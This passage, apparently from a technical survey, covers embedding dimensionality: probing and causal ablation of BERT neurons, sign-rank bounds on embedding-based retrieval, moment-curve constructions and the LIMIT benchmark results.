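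*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) combines fewer dimensions with coarser rounding. Several models kept at least 99% of their classification performance with less than 0.1% of the original storage. At 0.01%, all five models lost more than half of their retrieval score. This difference is unsurprising, since assigning a text to one of a few classes takes only a few bits, while retrieval has to distinguish many texts from one another. With eight bits per vector, one model classified better using two dimensions at 4 bits each than eight at 1 bit each, so the best trade-off between dimensions and precision also depends on the task.

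*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) used a similar test, shortening the embeddings of five models to their first 64 to 512 numbers. At 64 numbers, one model kept 80% of its retrieval score and another only 63%. Models with 4,096 dimensions generally did better than narrower ones, and the paper suggests that the wider models' information is more evenly distributed.

Unlike a random projection, this test depends on the basis, so it could in principle support such a conclusion. But it always keeps the first coordinates, and some embedding models are trained to put the most important information there. For these models, good performance after shortening would show that information is concentrated in those coordinates. The models also differ in more than width, so the better results may have another cause.

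### Random directions and single neurons

Comparing single neurons with random directions can show whether the neurons are special. Marshall and Kirchner made this comparison in GPT-2 XL using an explanation score, which measures how well a language model can predict activations from a written description. The tests of autoencoder latents used the same kind of score.

For single neurons, the score was high in the first layers, fell until about two thirds of the way through the model, and then rose again. Random projections showed the opposite pattern. If neurons were no different from other directions, the two patterns should match, so the result suggests that the role of neurons changes with depth. But the evidence is limited because the neuron scores came from earlier work that used a different model to predict activations.

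### Information the model uses

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers usually perform a causal ablation, in which they remove the information from the activation and measure how the output changes.

Hernandez and Andreas tested their subspaces this way by removing dimensions from BERT's final layer, either three that distinguish verb forms or four that distinguish noun forms. They used sentences of the form "The author that the senators hurt is okay", with either the noun or the verb hidden. Removing the verb dimensions made BERT worse at choosing between forms such as "is" and "are", but hardly affected its choice between "author" and "authors". Removing the noun dimensions impaired the choice of noun form but hardly affected the choice of verb form. Removing the verb dimensions also lowered the total probability that BERT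 gave to verbs in the verb's position only from 0.54 to 0.50, so the damage was mostly limited to choosing the verb's form.

This is much better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses the information. Four random dimensions out of 768 would contain only about 0.5% of the squared length of any given direction, so removing them should have had little effect. But the intervention was in the final layer, so it tests only what the output step uses, not what the other layers compute.

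Probing and intervention can also rank neurons differently. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three ways of ranking neurons in multilingual BERT. The ranking that gave the best probe accuracy with small sets of neurons was generally the least effective for changing the model's output.

The type of intervention also matters, because setting neurons to zero can make them seem unimportant even when shifting their values causes many errors. In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without causing more errors, but the word to be predicted was visible in the input, which made the task easy. Zeroing 50 neurons chosen for Spanish grammatical gender produced errors on only 1% of words. Shifting the same neurons towards their average values for the other gender produced errors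 on 49%, and in 37% of cases the model gave the right word with the wrong gender.

Redundancy can hide causal effects too. Suppose a vector contains two copies of a fact, and the probe reads one while the model uses the other. Changing the probe's copy has no effect on the output, even though the model uses the fact. Tucker and colleagues address this by randomly masking the probe's inputs during training, which encourages the probe to use every copy. With these dropout probes, they found that a question-answering version of BERT used grammatical structure, although an earlier method had found no effect.

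Probes trained on random projections have a similar problem. In the 256-dimension example, the best probe's direction in the original space has a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true signal direction. Removing the probe's direction from the activation leaves 97% of the difference between the classes, so the model's output might barely change even if it depends entirely on the signal. A causal test should therefore use directions fitted to the full activation vector.

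## Relations that a vector of fixed width cannot encode

Random projections roughly preserve the distances between existing vectors. Other applications need vectors whose inner products follow a pattern chosen in advance. An embedding-based search system, for example, gives every document and query a vector, and returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. The relevant documents have to score higher than the irrelevant ones for every query, and for some patterns of relevance, no set of vectors of a given width can achieve this.

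### Sign-rank

Suppose that three queries have one relevant document each, with 1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Query 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Query 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 3, so vectors need three dimensions to reproduce its numbers exactly. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce the signs. If the document vectors are unit vectors 120° apart in a plane and each query has the same vector as its document, the inner products are 1 for the relevant document and −0.5 for the others. One dimension isn't enough, because the signs in any two rows would then be either identical or all opposite.

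The sign-rank of a matrix of signs is the smallest rank of any real matrix with the same signs. Inner products between vectors of width d form a matrix of rank at most d, so the vectors need a width of at least the sign-rank to reproduce the signs. If each query can have its own threshold instead of zero, this minimum can drop by at most one. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (2026) applies the bound outside search, to vectors that encode which points of a network are reachable from which others.

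When each query has one relevant document, the sign-rank is 3 for four documents and stays at 3 however many are added. The documents can be placed on a circle in two dimensions, where a straight line can separate any one from the rest, and the third dimension supplies the threshold. However, the scores get very close together as documents are added. With 1,000 evenly spaced documents, the relevant one scores only 0.00002 more than its neighbours. With a million, the difference is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to represent in 32-bit arithmetic when the scores are near 1.

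### Sets of documents that a query can return

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) used sign-rank to argue that vector width limits which sets of k documents a search system can return. Sign-rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any width there is a pattern of relevance that vectors of that width can't reproduce. This does not imply that every large enough collection contains a pair of documents that no query can return as its top two results.

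The version published in 2026 has a different theorem, which requires a margin. Weller and colleagues (2026) assume that all vectors have length 1 and that, for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number of sets, C(n, k), is then at most (1 + 1/γ)^d, so

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof is another packing argument. Take the queries u and u′ for two different sets. Some document v is in the first set only, and some document v′ is in the second set only. The first query scores v at least 2γ above v′, and the second does the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives

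⟨u − u′, v − v′⟩ ≥ 4γ.

Since v − v′ has length at most 2, the two queries are at least 2γ apart. The bound then follows from the volume argument for the packing number.

For γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the theorem requires at least 12 dimensions when k is 2, 52 when k is 10, and 3,296 when k is 1,000. Weller and colleagues point out that the requirements for large k and n exceed the widths used in web search. But at this margin, no width would be enough for k = 1,000. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, show that the score gap can't exceed about 1/√k in a large collection, whatever the width. The gap is at most the distance between the average vector of the relevant documents and that of the rest, and for some set of k documents this distance is no more than about 1/√k. The gap of 0.2 that γ = 0.1 requires is therefore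 impossible once k exceeds 25. With γ = 0.01, which this limit allows for k = 1,000, the theorem requires about 1,700 dimensions.

### The moment curve

Without a required margin, 2k dimensions are enough to return any k documents, however many there are. For k = 2, give each document a different number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). These points lie on the moment curve. To return the documents numbered a and b, use the polynomial

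−(t − a)²(t − b)²,

which is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else. When it is multiplied out, the coefficients of t, t², t³ and t⁴ are the query vector, and the constant term only shifts all the scores equally.

For a = 2 and b = 3, the query vector is (60, −37, 10, −1), and the scores of six documents are as follows.

| Document (t) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
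| Score | 32 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 0 | −108 |

Documents 2 and 3 come first, however many documents are added at other values of t. The same construction works for any k, with one squared factor for each relevant document. Geometrically, a hyperplane can separate any k points of the curve from the rest.

Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl published a construction of this kind in 1985. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) report that the pattern containing every set of k documents has a sign-rank of exactly 2k + 1 if there are more than 3k documents. Vectors of width 4,096 can therefore return every set of up to 2,048 documents from a collection of any size, but not every set of 2,049 from a collection of 10,000. Wang and colleagues call the smallest sufficient width the minimal embeddable dimension. They prove that for inner products,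 distances and cosine similarity, it is proportional to k and does not depend on the size of the collection.

The simplest reading of the 2025 argument is therefore wrong for small k. In an appendix to the later version, Weller and colleagues say that their original proof is correct but that the sign-rank for all sets of k documents depends only on k. They add that the construction needs infinite precision in general, so it isn't feasible in practice.

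Finite precision is enough for any fixed number of documents, but the required precision grows with that number. Bangachev and colleagues calculate that for k = 2 in five dimensions, the construction guarantees a margin of about 1/(1.4 × (2n)⁴) for n documents. For a million documents, that is 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which would take about 85 bits per number. Other arrangements may do much better, but none can keep the margin constant as documents are added. The packing theorem implies that the margin for a million documents in five dimensions is at most 0.005.

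### Freely optimised vectors

Weller and colleagues also trained vectors directly, without text or a language model, to test how many documents a given width can handle. They created one vector for each document and one query vector for each pair of documents, then used gradient descent to make each pair the top two results for its query. They added documents until training no longer got every query right. Figures marked with an asterisk are extrapolations from a cubic curve fitted to widths of 4 to 45.

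| Width | Documents at the limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 45 | 626 |
| 512 | 500,000* |
| 1,024 | 4 million* |
| 4,096 | 250 million* |

Weller and colleagues call this the best case, and conclude that even the largest widths can't represent all combinations in web search. But the moment curve has no such limit at a width of 4, so the experiment measures only what the training method found, which is less than what is possible.

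The extrapolated limits are too low even if relevant documents must outscore all others by a large margin. The Reed–Solomon construction described earlier gives 1.07 billion directions in 4,096 dimensions, with overlaps between 0 and 0.0625. Suppose each document's vector points in a different one of these directions, and each query vector is the sum of the vectors of its two relevant documents, rescaled to length 1. The two relevant documents then score at least 0.70, and all others score less than 0.09. This construction handles four times as many documents as the extrapolated limit, with a gap three times the 0.2 that Weller and colleagues consider typical of real models.

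The training objective explains much of the difference. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss, which compares the scores of the relevant documents with those of all documents through a softmax. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which is computed for each query–document pair separately. The width needed grew roughly as the cube root of the number of documents with InfoNCE, as before, but with the sigmoid loss it stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five and hardly depended on the number of documents.

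Weller and colleagues acknowledge similar results for the sigmoid loss, but note that those results assume no margin, whereas the InfoNCE objective is to maximize the margin. This doesn't explain the difference, because Bangachev and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss also produced larger margins in tests at widths of 6, 18 and 30.

### The LIMIT dataset

To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents are short lists of things a person likes, such as "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples", and its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes Quokkas?". Each query has two relevant documents, both from the same group of 46. That group has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly all of them. A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents.

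The table gives recall, the share of relevant documents among the top results.

| Model | Width | Top 2 of 46 documents | Top 100 of 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
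| GTE-ModernColBERT | Several vectors per text | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | Keyword matching | 97.8% | 93.6% |

These results are very poor for such easy questions, but width can't be the main reason. LIMIT uses 1,850 different attributes, so every model in the table with a width of 3,072 or 4,096 could give each attribute a direction perpendicular to all the others. A document's vector could be the sum of the directions for the attributes that person likes, of which there are at most 50, rescaled to length 1. A query along one attribute's direction would then score at least 0.14 for people who like that attribute and zero for everyone else.

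Weller and colleagues' own results support this. Their freely optimised vectors solved the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, and they write that the models' failure suggests "other architectural weaknesses". They also fine-tuned an embedding model on LIMIT. It placed at most 2.8% of relevant documents in the top ten after training on similar queries about other attributes, but 98.4% after training on the test queries themselves, with only 32 dimensions. Recall fell as they shortened the models' vectors, but shortening a trained vector also discards information stored in the removed coordinates.

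Later work has examined the difficulty of learning as a separate limit. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that, on realistic search benchmarks too, embedding models often do far worse than the arrangement of their document vectors would allow. The paper also proves that, even when suitable query vectors exist, finding a good query encoder can be computationally hard for algorithms that use only aggregate statistics of the training data. These algorithms include gradient-based training under certain conditions on precision and batch size.

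### Why the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't conflict

The lemma says that a projection can approximately preserve the geometry of existing vectors. It doesn't guarantee that vectors with a desired pattern of inner products exist. If some high-dimensional vectors separate relevant from irrelevant documents by a wide margin, a projection can preserve that separation, as in the previous section. The lemma doesn't help when no vectors of any width have a wide margin, because there is no such separation to preserve.

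The largest possible margin for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues use the lemma to compress only the document vectors, then prove that suitable query vectors still exist. For n documents, this requires order k log n dimensions, whereas applying the lemma to the query vectors as well would require order k² log n, because there are so many queries. They also prove that order k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary for the largest margin. The width needed for good retrieval of small sets therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents.

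A stricter requirement is that every inner product be within a tolerance ε of a given score. The smallest width that achieves this is called the approximate rank (*Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity*, 2026). For queries with one relevant document each, three dimensions can produce the right signs for any number of documents. But keeping the relevant scores within 0.1 of 1 and the others within 0.1 of 0 takes a width that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents.

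### From search to residual streams

The result applies to the last step of a language model, where the final vector acts as the query and the rows of the unembedding matrix act as the documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a suitable matrix, every set of up to 2,048 tokens could have the highest logits for some final vector, but no matrix could achieve this for every set of 2,049. With the trained matrix, many smaller sets may never have the highest logits. An attention head also compares one query with many keys by inner products. Its vectors have 128 numbers, so with suitable keys, any set of up to 64 positions could have the highest scores for some query.

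For linear probes in the middle of the model, the activation acts as the query, the probe vectors act as the documents, and the k active features are the set to return. Garg and colleagues require order k² log m dimensions, while Bangachev and colleagues require k log n. The bounds differ because Garg and colleagues assume that the activation is a sum of fixed feature directions, while Bangachev and colleagues let the query vector be chosen separately for each set. Layers are nonlinear, so a model could in principle compute such vectors.

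Sign-rank doesn't limit nonlinear readers. On the moment curve, the second, third and fourth coordinates are powers of the first, t, so a reader that can multiply needs only t. An MLP can approximate these products, which reduces the required width from four numbers to one. The precision needed for that number still grows with the number of documents.

A transformer also doesn't have to compress a whole document into one vector, since attention can read the vectors at every position. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt, and it answered every query correctly. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether one long vector could replace several shorter ones of the same total length. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*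 (2026) proves that, for one family of relations, a single vector needs exponentially more width than several vectors do. These proofs concern search systems with a fixed rule for comparing sets of vectors, so they don't measure the advantage that attention gives a language model. The limits for single vectors matter most when later computation can read only one vector, as when a crammed vector replaces a text.
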